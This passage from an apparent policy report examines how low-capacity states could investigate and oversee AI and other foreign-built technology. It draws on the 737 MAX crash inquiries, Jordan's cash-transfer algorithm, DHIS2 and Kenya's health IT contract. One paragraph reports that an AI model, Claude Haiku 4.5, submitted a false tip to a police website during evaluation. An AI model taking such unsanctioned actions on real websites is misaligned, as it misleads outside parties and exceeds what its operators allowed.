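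The United States, as the manufacturer's home state, contributed most of the specialised help. With KNKT's approval, its investigation agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), supervised a test of a deliberately misaligned sensor on a similar aircraft. In early December, five weeks after the crash, Indonesian and American officials spent four days in Boeing's engineering simulator with staff from Boeing and Lion Air. They reproduced the warnings and repeated trim commands, and studied how much work these created for the pilots.

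American investigators also visited Xtra Aerospace, the Florida company that had repaired the sensor. Xtra had used a measuring instrument with two settings and no written instructions for choosing between them. If a technician chose the wrong setting, the repaired sensor could have a large error and still pass its final checks. KNKT concluded that this had most likely happened. American regulators revoked the company's repair certificate on the day the Indonesian report came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

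Ethiopia depended more heavily on foreign facilities. EAIB sent both recorders to the French investigation agency, the BEA, at Le Bourget, near Paris. Ethiopian officials travelled with them, and French staff read the data under the direct supervision of Ethiopia's investigator-in-charge. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, Ethiopia chose France to keep the work independent of the American manufacturer. The NTSB still took part on behalf of the United States, where the aircraft was built. NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* leaves the release of all investigative information to the Ethiopian government.

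### What Indonesia found out about the software

KNKT could trace the fault to decisions Boeing had made years earlier. In its safety analysis, Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major". The higher ratings, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", would have required a more rigorous study of what could fail and how. Boeing gave the lower rating partly because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. In its simulator tests, Boeing had never let MCAS push the stabiliser to its full limit, and it had not assessed what repeated activations would do.

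The pilots could not have learned about any of this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals and training. The aircraft also lacked an alert that should have shown them the two sensors disagreed. KNKT found that Boeing had not submitted required documents, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, had not supervised the company closely enough.

Indonesia had missed the problem when it approved the aircraft. In April 2017 a small team from its aviation authority spent ten days at a Boeing plant near Seattle, where Boeing's presentations included MCAS. The officials ran short of time and asked for more. They eventually raised nine additional requirements, on matters such as bilingual signs, ditching and electrical systems, but none concerned MCAS. Two years later Indonesian investigators explained the weaknesses of MCAS in detail. By then they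 knew which system to examine, and they had recordings of it failing. A state may therefore be able to investigate a system it could not have audited properly beforehand.

The report also criticised Indonesian organisations. KNKT addressed recommendations to Lion Air, its maintenance company, Indonesia's air traffic service and the national aviation authority, as well as to Boeing, Xtra and the FAA. It listed nine contributing factors (Molloy 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). KNKT would have been easier to dismiss if it had blamed only foreign companies.

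Boeing changed the software. It says MCAS now operates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and can never push harder than a pilot can pull. The NTSB drew on the two inquiries to send the FAA seven recommendations on assessing new designs.

These changes came too late for the passengers of flight 302, which crashed 132 days after the first accident. By then, Boeing and the FAA had sent airlines information about MCAS. Ethiopian Airlines passed it to pilots through a document system called Logipad, which, according to the BEA, could not show whether they had read and understood it.

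### What the Americans and French disputed

Indonesia published its report within a year, but Ethiopia's inquiry took three years and nine months. AviationPros attributes the delay partly to the pandemic and the civil war in Tigray.

The BEA accepted that MCAS had played a part, but objected to Ethiopia naming it as the only probable cause. It wanted the report to include what the pilots did before MCAS first activated. When the stall warning began, they should have disconnected the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Instead the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and neither pilot reduced the engines' take-off power. The aircraft accelerated past its maximum speed of 340 knots, and the controls became too heavy to move. The first officer had only about 300 hours of flying experience, and the BEA complained that Ethiopia had cut the parts of the cockpit transcript that showed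 his difficulties.

The two sides also disagreed about why the sensor gave a false reading. The BEA cites tests by the manufacturer that ruled out every cause except an impact with a foreign object, most likely a bird. The Ethiopian investigators had received these results in Addis Ababa in September 2019, but attributed the false reading to electrical faults in the aircraft.

The American agency made similar criticisms. In December 2022 the NTSB (2022) took the "unusual step" of publishing its own comments because Ethiopia had left them out of the final report. A month later, the NTSB (2023) added objections to several findings. Annex 13 lets participating states ask for their comments to be appended to a report. Both agencies protested that Ethiopia had broken this rule, but nobody had the power to enforce it.

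Every party had an interest in the outcome. Boeing is one of America's largest exporters, and the Ethiopian state owns the airline, which also served as a technical adviser to the inquiry. The French case about the pilots' actions is strong, and Ethiopia's own chronology supports it, showing engine power close to its take-off setting for most of the flight. But the Indonesian findings make it harder to hold the crew mainly responsible. Boeing had relied on pilots to respond correctly amid several simultaneous alarms, and two crews in different countries had failed to do so.

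How the dispute unfolded is both encouraging and troubling for a low-capacity state. No single organisation controlled all the evidence. Ethiopia could publish conclusions that the maker's government disliked, and French and American investigators, who had seen the same data, could then explain publicly what they thought was wrong with those conclusions.

### Even with a treaty, many states are weak investigators

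Indonesia has its own recorder laboratory, so its success is weak evidence about countries without one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that administers the Chicago Convention, audits how well states supervise aviation. It scores each state by the share of a standard set of questions that the state answers satisfactorily. In the early 2020s, the world average for accident investigation was a little over half, among the lowest of the eight subjects ICAO audits, compared with about two-thirds for all subjects together.

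These scores measure laws, staffing, training and procedures, not the quality of any particular inquiry, and a state with a low score may still run a good one with foreign help. But after more than 70 years of common rules, many governments still lack the basic arrangements. A government starting from nothing on AI should expect slower progress, especially if it has no equivalent of the BEA to call on.

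### How AI differs

The first difference is who holds the evidence. International rules require airliners to carry recorders. The one on the Lion Air aircraft held 1,790 types of measurement from about 69 hours and 19 flights, so KNKT could see faults that began days before the crash. The recorder went straight into official custody. When a clinic consults a language model hosted abroad, the fullest record is usually on the vendor's servers, and the clinic may have only what the nurse copied into the patient's file.

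A vendor can change a hosted model overnight without changing its name, so investigators may not be able to tell which version failed. Boeing similarly enlarged the role of MCAS during development, and KNKT found that the FAA's specialists may not have known. But every aircraft carried an identifiable version of the software, and Boeing could reproduce it in a simulator weeks after the crash. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so an investigator who repeats a nurse's question may get a different answer. Investigators can't be sure what advice she received unless someone saved the original answer.

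No treaty gives a state the right to obtain this evidence. An Ethiopian investigator could call on American officials under Annex 13, but a health ministry must rely on its contract, its own courts and the vendor's goodwill. A vendor that cares about its reputation may cooperate readily, but goodwill is least dependable when the findings could cost the company money.

Many AI failures also go unnoticed. Everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, but a family in Kenya that pays a few hundred shillings too much each month cannot tell whether the formula is wrong for thousands of others. Even deaths can be hard to see in the statistics. Suppose 1 per cent of a hospital's patients die, and a faulty triage tool raises this to 1.2 per cent. A standard approximation gives the number of patients needed, both before and after the tool arrived, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change:

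patients needed in each period ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the average death rate, 0.011, and *d* is the increase, 0.002. The answer is about 43,500 patients in each period. By the time the hospital had treated that many with the tool, about 87 more would have died than in the earlier period. A clinic seeing 50 patients a day would need more than two years to reach that number of patients. A ministry that pooled records from many clinics could find the problem much sooner, provided the clinics recorded outcomes in the same way.

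In some respects AI is easier to investigate than an aircraft. There is no wreckage to recover, and an investigator who has the original model and inputs can rerun a case thousands of times for little money. The journalists who rebuilt Kenya's premium formula did so without using the government's computers. But MCAS and Kenya's formula both followed rules that an engineer could write down, and nobody can yet explain a large language model's answer so exactly. An investigator might establish that the model gave dangerous advice and that the nurse followed it, without learning why the model gave it. Those findings would usually be enough to decide whether to keep using the tool.

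### Schemes for reporting AI incidents

Governments and companies have begun to build reporting schemes, but these are much weaker than Annex 13. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm, the people affected and the system involved. A ministry with few staff could adopt this list as it stands, which would make its reports comparable with those from other countries. But the framework is voluntary, gives nobody the right to demand logs, and helps only after someone has noticed a failure. The European Union has gone further and made it a legal duty to report serious incidents.

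A small incident in the United States shows how much can depend on the vendor. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites during its evaluations and internal use. The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

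The police had held the tip since July, but Anthropic identified its own model as the sender. A large American police force has more technical staff than most of the agencies now buying AI in low-capacity states, and it still needed the company to tell it what had happened. A less open vendor might not have told the police.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, commits its signatories to sharing alerts about serious incidents. Only six countries signed it, including France and Canada. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have programmes in Rwanda. However, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the document sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

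Even a prompt alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can use it. Ethiopian Airlines, which received information about MCAS months before its own crash, employed trained pilots and had a system for sending them documents. A district clinic that received a warning about a language model might have nobody responsible for reading it.

### Has anyone officially investigated an AI failure?

No low-capacity state appears to have published an official investigation of an AI failure in a critical service. Governments may have investigated some failures privately, and a failure that looked like a clerical mistake would probably never have been recorded as an AI incident.

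The nearest cases fall short in different ways. Kenya's Ombudsman ordered the Social Health Authority to answer the journalists' request for information, but did not examine the premium formula. In Ghana, traders take disputed customs values to the same secretariat that supplies the figures on the system's success. The court-ordered examination of facial recognition in Buenos Aires was an official inquiry, but it concerned policing and took place in a country with far more engineers than Kenya or Ghana.

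A government could open an inquiry without waiting for a treaty. Ethiopia's transport minister set up the inquiry into flight 302 by a decree that also named its leader. A health minister with similar powers could do the same after a triage tool failed, and could require clinics and officials to hand over their records. But the decree would have no force over a vendor's servers in another country.

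## What does the record of donor-funded technology predict?

Poor countries depended on foreign builders and foreign money long before AI. For decades, donors have paid for public computer systems there, many of them designed abroad. Most assessments of these projects are negative, but they rest on weak measurements.

### How often did earlier projects fail?

The best-known estimate of how often e-government projects in developing countries fail comes from *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003) by Richard Heeks, who studied technology and development at the University of Manchester. According to his figures, as quoted in *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014), 35 per cent of projects failed totally: the government never used the system or abandoned it at once. Another 50 per cent were partial failures, which missed major goals or had significant undesirable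 results, and the remaining 15 per cent succeeded.

These numbers are much less reliable than they look. They are Heeks's estimates and do not come from a random sample of projects. "Partial failure" is also a very broad category. *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales*, a briefing from his group at the University of Manchester, puts Britain's £12.4 billion health service computer programme in it, and adds that people might call the same programme a success ten years later. Governance Now's *Execution tripping e-gov* repeats the same three percentages but wrongly credits them to "a World Bank study", which makes them seem more authoritative than they are.

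*Capturing Technology for Development*, a 2011 report by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, examined a random sample of 91 Bank projects that had a technology component, in fields such as health, education and public administration. It set aside those in which technology played a minor part, which left 66. In 59 per cent of these, the technology had achieved its intended results or was likely to. The figure was 66 per cent for projects that delivered services to the public and about half for those meant to improve government itself. In more than 70 per cent of the government projects, the Bank and the borrower had changed, cancelled or badly delayed the technology.

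The 59 per cent figure comes from 66 projects, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. More seriously, 82 per cent of the evaluated projects were still running, so most of the reported results were forecasts. David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, criticised the evaluation because it judged projects against their own stated objectives and rarely compared outcomes with what would have happened without the projects. The evaluation credited Bank-supported reforms in Armenia with raising mobile phone use from 10 to 85 per cent of the population between 2005 and 2009, when the industry was growing fast anyway.

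A conference speaker soon misquoted the evaluation, according to LIRNEasia's *How evaluations get reported* (2012), saying the evaluators had labelled 80 per cent of the Bank's $4.2 billion in technology spending a failure. The evaluators had made no such finding, and much of that money had gone into private telephone companies.

Financial management systems, the software governments use to budget, pay bills and keep accounts, have a longer history. *Financial Management Information Systems* (Dener, Watkins and Dorotinsky) counted 87 World Bank-financed projects in 51 countries since 1984, at a cost of more than $2.2 billion. Technology accounted for $938 million of that, or about 43 per cent. A later count on the World Bank's *Financial Management Information Systems (FMIS)* page reached 171 projects in 87 countries. The lending grew despite warnings of serious delays and limited success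 from International Monetary Fund staff, including in *Introducing Financial Management Information Systems in Developing Countries* (Khemani, 2008). *Lessons from reforming financial management information systems* (Hashim and Piatti-Fünfkirchen) reviewed the reforms and found little evidence on why they worked or failed.

The same two researchers offered an explanation for the poor results. Piatti-Fünfkirchen and Hashim (2018), in *What We Can Learn from Tolstoy about FMIS*, compare these systems to the families in *Anna Karenina*: success needs many things to go right, and one serious deficiency is enough for failure. A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. If a project must meet *n* independent conditions and has probability *p* of meeting each, then:

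chance of success = *p*ⁿ

A project that must meet seven conditions, with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each, succeeds 48 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, it succeeds 21 per cent of the time. These figures assume the conditions are independent, but a well-run ministry tends to meet several at once, so the true odds are better for strong agencies and worse for weak ones.

Heeks argued that projects fail because of the gap between what designers assume and what is true on the ground. An assessor scores that gap from 0 to 10 on each of seven dimensions: information, technology, work processes, people's objectives and values, staffing and skills, management structures, and time and money. A high total is a warning to shrink the design or prepare the organisation first. Kenya's premium formula would score high on information, because it relied on a 2021 survey to describe households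 in 2024. It would score much lower on technology, since a linear regression runs on any computer.

The scores are judgments, and an assessor who already knows that a project failed will find large gaps. The method also misses some failures. Masiero's *The Origins of Failure* uses a case from the Indian state of Kerala to examine systems that officials implement well, and that match users' view of reality, but that still disappoint the people they were meant to serve. Kissaka, of the University of Dar es Salaam, and co-authors combined earlier studies and found 18 causal factors with 181 root causes. The most prevalent factor was poor specification of what the system had to do. A longer list of causes doesn't make failure easier to predict, because an investigator could find several of them in almost any project, including one that worked.

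### Institutions that only look right

In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock tried to explain why governments can receive decades of help and still be unable to carry out their own policies. Their explanation starts with isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the look of a working institution without its function. Donors can see whether a country has passed a procurement law, but have trouble seeing whether officials follow it. A ministry can therefore keep its funding by passing laws and opening offices, and has little reason to do the harder work of changing what its staff do.

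The theory's other main idea is premature load-bearing, in which a government gives a new agency tasks far beyond its capacity. The agency does not grow stronger by attempting them and may end up weaker, because its staff fall behind, take short cuts and learn that nobody expects them to follow the formal rules. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting from a specific local problem, trying small solutions and adding tasks as the organisation proves it can handle them.

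*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an experiment in Rajasthan, India, that shows how an organisation can adopt a technology without changing. Government nurses were often absent, so a charity began recording attendance with machines that stamped the date and time, and the health administration agreed to cut the pay of those who stayed away. Attendance rose sharply at first. The machines kept accurate records, but the administration did not want to act on them and let nurses claim more and more exempt days. Within about a year and a half the scheme had no effect.

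AI policy offers a newer test of mimicry. Bangladesh's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with some of a court's powers. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (2026), Chowdhury and Das, former civil servants in Bangladesh, expect one of the bodies, a data authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan, most with no background in machine learning. Ghana launched its AI strategy in October 2023, but the Responsible AI Office it promised did not exist in April 2026. The ethics council planned in Indonesia's 2020 strategy did not exist then either.

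Bangladesh's plan also looks like premature load-bearing. If a careful impact assessment took one official three months, a dozen officials working on nothing else could complete 48 a year. A government using more systems than that would have to skip some assessments or approve them with little scrutiny. Ghana may have overloaded its customs appeals secretariat in the same way.

Missing offices do not prove mimicry, though. Only eight of the European Union's 27 member states had formally designated their enforcement bodies by the AI Act's August 2025 deadline, and nobody would say the other nineteen were merely copying the look of a state. Some of the evidence on Rwanda is also old. Chowdhury and Das report that the country had raised $1.2 million of the $76.5 million its AI policy needed, but that figure is from 2023, the year the cabinet approved the policy.

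The theory's main weakness is that an institution under construction looks much like an empty imitation, and critics can usually tell them apart only after several years, when the outcome is known. Philipp Krause, then at the Overseas Development Institute in London, argued in 2013 that copying is not necessarily harmful, because governments that work well today also borrowed institutions from one another, and those institutions sometimes began to work only later. Even an institution that exists mostly on paper can be useful to people outside government, as customs law was to Ghana's traders. The theory's remedy, small experiments, also has less evidence behind it than its diagnosis, and it suits a local clinic reform better than a foreign AI model that the ministry cannot alter.

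The theory is probably most useful as a warning about scores. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines a framework for rating national cybersecurity that assessors have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. A country can earn a good mark for public awareness by running a campaign, even if few people hear of it. The paper also cites a comparison of seven leading indexes of AI readiness, which found an average correlation of only 33 to 47 per cent between them, so a funder's choice of index could change which governments it considers ready.

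### Jordan's cash-transfer algorithm

Jordan launched its Takaful cash-transfer programme in 2019 with World Bank support, and it did well on the measures that project evaluators use. The National Aid Fund, the government agency that runs it, paid 237,000 households for three months early in the pandemic and was making regular payments to 120,000 households in 2022. But Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) found that the algorithm used for the regular payments was depriving people of their right to social security.

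The Fund first checks whether a household is eligible, using records from 37 government agencies. It then ranks eligible households from poorest to least poor using 57 indicators, much as a proxy means test like Kenya's does, and pays them in that order until the places run out. The Fund automatically excludes any household with a car less than five years old, or a business worth 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) or more. An older car only lowers a household's chances. One woman in a poor southern village, whose family lost its payments in 2022, said they used their car to carry water and sometimes could not afford the diesel.

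Other indicators may be misleading. The formula treats high electricity use as a sign of wealth, but poorer families often live in badly insulated flats and keep old appliances. Nearly everyone who discussed electricity with Human Rights Watch used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300. The formula also counts only Jordanian citizens in household size, so the Fund treats a Jordanian woman whose husband and children are not citizens as a family of one. More accurate data would not correct this, because the exclusion is a rule, not a prediction error.

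The application form distorts the data before the formula uses it. Applicants must declare an income of at least about 80 per cent of their living expenses. Abdelhameed, a coffee-shop worker in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month and had expenses of 460. On that income he could declare at most about 312 dinars of expenses, so the form would understate his monthly shortfall by nearly 150 dinars. To declare all his expenses, he would have had to claim an income of 368 dinars. The Fund ranks people by their stated income whenever it is higher than the formula's estimate, so the invented income would have counted against him.

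Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews, 45 of them with people who had applied for support. The interviews can show how the rules affect particular families, but not how often the ranking is wrong. More than 400,000 households applied for the 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, so even a perfect formula would have turned away at least 70 per cent. Some of the hardship that interviewees described must therefore come from the limited budget, not the ranking. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the ranking with benefits for everyone in broad groups, such as children and old people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost just under 1 per cent of national income in its first year and slightly over 2 per cent by 2035.

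The Bank replied that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes in Jordan, and that 99.7 per cent of the $1.014 billion in its emergency project went directly to recipients. That is a good record on overheads, but it left only about $3 million for all operating costs and supervision. The Fund said that, apart from the automatic exclusions, no single indicator disqualified anyone. It said the expenses rule was a response to applicants who claimed high spending and no income. It refused to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were "constantly changing".

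The Fund has shown that it can respond to complaints. It stopped letting the algorithm set the size of each payment after people said the amounts were arbitrary and confusing. The Bank was helping to refine the formula and expected to release an evaluation, partly paid for by Britain, in July 2023, but it is unclear whether the error rates were ever made public. The following February, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2024) at New York University still described Takaful as an automated programme, and listed similar Bank-funded schemes across the region. Jordan's data protection law, still a bill when Human Rights Watch reported, has since passed. But Albayaydh and Flechais, who studied smart devices in Jordanian homes, argue that people there often cannot understand or use the protections such laws give them.

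Heeks's categories and the Bank's ratings would both fit this case poorly, because they are mainly based on whether a government installed a system and met the project's goals. Jordan did install one, and it delivers money quickly. But a project can succeed even if nobody finds out whether the right families receive the money, which oversight has to establish.

### Why DHIS2 lasted

DHIS2 is open-source software that clinics and districts use to report figures such as births, vaccinations and malaria cases. It grew out of work by local health researchers and the University of Oslo in post-apartheid South Africa in the 1990s. Health ministries in more than 70 countries now use it, and many run their own installations.

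The South African team began with a short list of figures that district managers needed, and let each district add others as long as it still reported those on the shared list. Staff could therefore use the data they collected, which gave them a reason to collect it properly. In DHIS2, a trained official can add a form or an indicator without writing code. Ministries pay no licence fee, and because the code is public, they can hire someone else if a contractor leaves.

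People mattered as much as the software. Braa, Monteiro and Sahay argued in *Networks of Action* (2004) that a health information project at a single site tends to end when the outside researchers leave. They proposed linking many sites so that each could borrow software, training and experience from the others. Regional groups in Africa and Asia now support nearby ministries. Norway's aid agency and other donors also kept paying for decades, far longer than a normal project lasts.

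A government could control a system without hosting it on its own machines. Manya, Braa and colleagues reported in 2012 that Kenya's health ministry had used a rented cloud server when it took DHIS2 nationwide the year before, because its own connection was too poor. The ministry could still decide what the system recorded and move it elsewhere. A clinic has less control over a language model that only the vendor can run.

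DHIS2 has lasted, and a fair test would also count the open-source health projects that have been forgotten. Many countries still depend on foreign money for training and support, and the core programmers are still in Oslo. Much of the data is incomplete or late. The software also does a simpler job than AI. It adds up reports, and an official who doubts a total can call the clinic. Many national installations hold only monthly totals for each clinic, so they could reveal a sudden rise in deaths but not whether a triage tool had misjudged the patients who died.

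### Uganda's halt and America's cuts

By 2012 Uganda had so many digital health pilots that its health ministry could not keep track of them. *Scaling Up mHealth* (Tomlinson et al., 2013) reported that about 23 of 36 mobile health projects there in 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot stage. Workshop notes from the University of Manchester call this a replication failure, meaning that a pilot works but cannot be reproduced on a larger scale. Pilots often have extra staff, new phones and a foreign team on call, which a national service does not have.

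In January 2012 the head of Uganda's health services ordered a halt to new digital health projects that the ministry had not approved. Sponsors had to show that their systems would work with the government's own. *Beyond Pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) describes how mTrac, which lets health workers report disease and medicine stocks by text message, reached national scale under the ministry. Nobody seems to have measured whether the halt itself reduced waste, and it may have stopped some useful projects. But the halt required very little technical skill, because a ministry could refuse to let 36 systems start even if it could not have tested them.

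Refusing projects does not protect a ministry from losing one it already relies on when the funder leaves. In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and over the following weeks cancelled most of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID. The data systems of PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, went offline within days of the freeze, and people abroad lost access to reports and analytical tools. FEWS NET, which had warned of famines since the 1980s, took its website down for months. The Demographic and Health Surveys programme, which had measured births, deaths and illness in about 90 countries, stopped work in February, though other funders, including the Gates Foundation, later paid to finish some of the surveys.

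PEPFAR's main reporting system was built on DHIS2, the same software the health ministries used, so the shutdown allows an unusually clean comparison between donor and ministry control. An American agency controlled PEPFAR's version and could switch it off, while a ministry could keep running its own installation without Washington's permission. The ministry could still end up short of HIV data, because American money had paid many of the clerks who entered it.

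Losing the surveys could damage oversight for longer, because in many countries they were the best source of health data independent of the agencies an auditor would examine. A government that adopts a predictive health tool after its last good survey may have no reliable way to find out who the tool misses.

### What carries over to AI

The old failure rates are a poor guide to AI projects. Heeks's 35 per cent is the share of systems that governments never put into use or dropped at once, and many of those needed servers, cabling and months of installation. A nurse can reach a hosted language model on a phone she already owns, so total failures should become rarer. Pilots should also be easier to expand. But cheap pilots will multiply, and a ministry could face Uganda's problem with several hundred projects instead of 36.

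As fewer systems fail at the start, more will stay in use with faults that nobody has measured, as in Jordan and Kenya. These faults are harder to notice than an abandoned system, because project reports can describe a faulty system as a success for years. Governments will probably need more oversight for AI than they did for older technology, even if AI projects do better on the usual measures.

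The organisational findings apply to AI with little change. Hosting a model abroad does not fix out-of-date surveys, managers who ignore unwelcome results or an understaffed appeals office. Heeks described e-government in Africa as "an imported concept based on imported designs", and the description fits a general-purpose model built in California even better. Such a model can adapt its wording to a Rwandan clinic, which may narrow the gap between design and reality, but a later update by the vendor could reopen a gap that local staff thought they had closed.

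Dependence on outsiders is likely to be worse with hosted AI than it was with DHIS2. A ministry that lost its DHIS2 support contract could keep using the old version while it looked for help. If a company withdraws a hosted model, or a foundation stops paying for it, clinics lose it the same day and have no old version to fall back on. A ministry could avoid this by running a model with published weights itself, but it would then need to supply the servers and engineers that the hosting company would otherwise provide.

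## How do purchase contracts limit oversight?

A government that depends on an outside supplier may suddenly lose a system, or may be unable to leave the supplier. Vendor lock-in means that a deployer cannot change supplier, or run the service itself, at a bearable cost. Some lock-in would arise under any contract, because staff get used to a system and years of records accumulate in it. The rest comes from clauses that officials accepted before the system was running, when they knew least about it.

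Kenya's health IT contract, on which state auditors have published findings, shows how purchase contracts limit oversight. The premium formula is a small part of the system the contract covers. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General’s Summary Report on National Government 2023/2024* (2025), the health ministry agreed to a price of KSh 104.8 billion (about $810 million) with a consortium that includes Safaricom. The ministry chose the consortium through a "specially permitted" procedure without competitive bidding, and the purchase was not in its procurement plan or medium-term budget.

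### From specification to exit

A specification lists what the vendor must deliver, so an auditor needs it to show that the vendor has fallen short. Kenya's contract set aside KSh 7.02 billion for training, support and customer education, but did not specify how many health workers to train or how many public clinics and hospitals would get the system. The consortium could train 5,000 people or 50,000 and meet the contract either way. A contract for a predictive model has a similar gap if it sets no error limit. If a ministry orders a premium calculator without specifying how much it may overcharge poor households, a badly wrong calculator still meets the contract.

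When a purchase contract is confidential, journalists and patients can't check it. The Star (2025) describes Kenya's contract as tightly guarded. Secrecy also weakens the ministry, because a rival company can't easily price a replacement without seeing the terms of the current contract.

Ownership matters most when the state and the vendor are in a dispute. Under the Kenyan contract, the consortium keeps the software and all intellectual property, and only the infrastructure passes to the state, according to People Daily's *Auditor General exposes glaring breaches of law in Ksh104B SHA system*. The ministry could therefore own the servers and still need the consortium's permission to run the software on them. A ministry may also own every patient record but be unable to move them to another system if only the vendor can export them in a form that system can read.

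Kenya has done better on hosting than a government that rents a model abroad. Anthony Lenaiyara, who heads the state's Digital Health Agency, says that no health data should leave the country and that the project includes three data centres (Kamau 2026, *SHA Recovers Millions as Health Facilities Admit to Fraudulent Claims*). Kenyan courts have jurisdiction over servers in Kenya, but officials also need the administrator's passwords. The country's eCitizen platform shows the risk of leaving control with a vendor. The Auditor-General called the vendor's control a single point of failure, Nation reports. According to Eastleigh Voice's *Audit flags Sh44.8bn mystery on eCitizen, exposes weak controls and vendor grip*, revenue statements differed so much from the platform's own figures that auditors could not verify who had received KSh 44.8 billion.

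Update rights determine who may correct a fault, and People Daily reports that the state has no right to alter the health system. It is also unclear which version is in use. The Digital Health Agency's annual report for the year to June 2025 lists "Means Testing Tool Version 2" as complete and fully operational, but in November 2025 the Social Health Authority (SHA) still called the old regression its current model. Version 2 may be a new form that uses the same formula, or the two agencies may disagree about which model is running.

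The exit terms are the most disputed part. According to the Auditor-General's summary, the contract prohibits the ministry from developing a competing system. The clause quoted in Eastleigh Voice's *Ruto’s government has no control over Sh104bn SHA system it procured* looks narrower. Under it, state bodies may not "access all or any part of the system to build a product or service" that competes with it. Software licences often contain such a rule to stop customers from copying the product. On that reading, Kenya could build a rival from scratch. But the clause also mentions "similar functionalities", and a cautious official would be reluctant to test its meaning before the London Court of International Arbitration, where the contract sends disputes. Foreign suppliers commonly ask for neutral arbitration, but going to London makes a dispute expensive. Arbitration is also usually private,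 so evidence about a failure might never become public.

Retraining adds to the cost of leaving. If Kenya switched with five years left on the contract, and retraining staff cost the same KSh 7.02 billion, a replacement would have to be about KSh 1.4 billion a year cheaper to cover retraining alone, not counting the cost of moving records. The current price averages about KSh 10.5 billion a year over ten years.

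The auditors found these problems by reading the contract, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Their findings reached the press in March 2025, five months after the insurance scheme opened, when the contract already bound the ministry. In the audit report, the Auditor-General also complains that ministries often leave her findings unresolved and seldom face sanctions for it.

### How Kenya pays, and the government's reply

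The consortium is to recover its money through ten years of fees, set at 2.5 per cent of members' contributions to SHA, 5 per cent of claims from health facilities and 1.5 per cent for a service that tracks medicines. The ministry projected that the fees would raise KSh 111 billion, only about 6 per cent more than the price. The auditors found no baseline survey to support the projection. They also found that the fees go into an escrow account, held on behalf of both sides, and that the contract does not disclose who can sign for it (Ndungu (2025), in *State sinks Ksh.104.8B into SHA system it neither owns nor controls*).

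Early figures suggest the projection was optimistic. The ministry reported that SHA collected KSh 20.9 billion and paid KSh 18.2 billion in claims in roughly its first five months. The agreed fees on those sums come to about KSh 1.4 billion, but meeting the projection would take an average of KSh 4.6 billion every five months. The scheme was new, and the charge on medicines would add to the fees. Still, contributions and claims would have to grow several times over, or someone would have to make up the difference.

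President William Ruto denies that the state paid KSh 104 billion for the system. "We didn't purchase the technology outright but engaged investors who own the equipment," he said, as quoted in Tongola's *Ruto denies Sh104bn SHA technology contract*. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the treasury paid the whole sum at the start, but it does not answer the auditors' main point, because it confirms that somebody else owns the system. His statement is also consistent with the contract's promise to transfer the infrastructure, if the transfer comes at the end.

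Lenaiyara replies in more detail that the money covers 43 systems used across public, faith-based and private facilities, along with data centres, patient files and the tracking of imported medicines. Only two of the 43 belong to SHA, and they cost KSh 25 a year for each person covered. For the 33.7 million people registered by November 2026, that is about KSh 840 million a year, less than a tenth of what the fees are supposed to raise. He may well be right that the insurance software is cheap, but then most of the money raised from insurance contributions and claims pays for something else, and members who think they are buying health cover are also financing the country's health IT.

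### What is known about Ghana's contract

Ghana's customs contract is harder to judge because the Ghana Revenue Authority (GRA) has not released it. In April 2026, the GRA's head, Anthony Sarpong, defended the purchase, saying it had been made with "the highest level of transparency" and that Parliament had approved the selection (MyJoyOnline, 2026). He declined to give the cost, saying only that the government would bear it.

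His main critic is Joseph Cudjoe, a former minister for public enterprises from the New Patriotic Party, which is now in opposition. The table compares Cudjoe's claims in *My third true dare* (Cudjoe, 2026) with officials' statements and news reports.

| Question | Officials and news reports | Cudjoe's allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the vendor? | Truedare, a company based in Cyprus | Newly registered, with no relevant track record |
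| How did Ghana choose it? | Parliament approved the selection | Without competing bids |
| What does it earn? | Not disclosed | 13 or 20 per cent of extra revenue |
| What might that cost? | Not disclosed | GH¢2.8 billion to GH¢3.95 billion a year |

No public primary source supports any of the claims in the last column. Readers could check the vendor's age in Cyprus's company register, but they would need the contract to confirm the fee. Both sides could be right about the selection, since a parliament can approve a deal even if no other company was invited to bid. Ghana's constitution requires parliament to approve the government's major international business deals, so the vote may have been held more out of legal necessity than openness. The vote also gave members of parliament, but not traders, a chance to ask about the terms.

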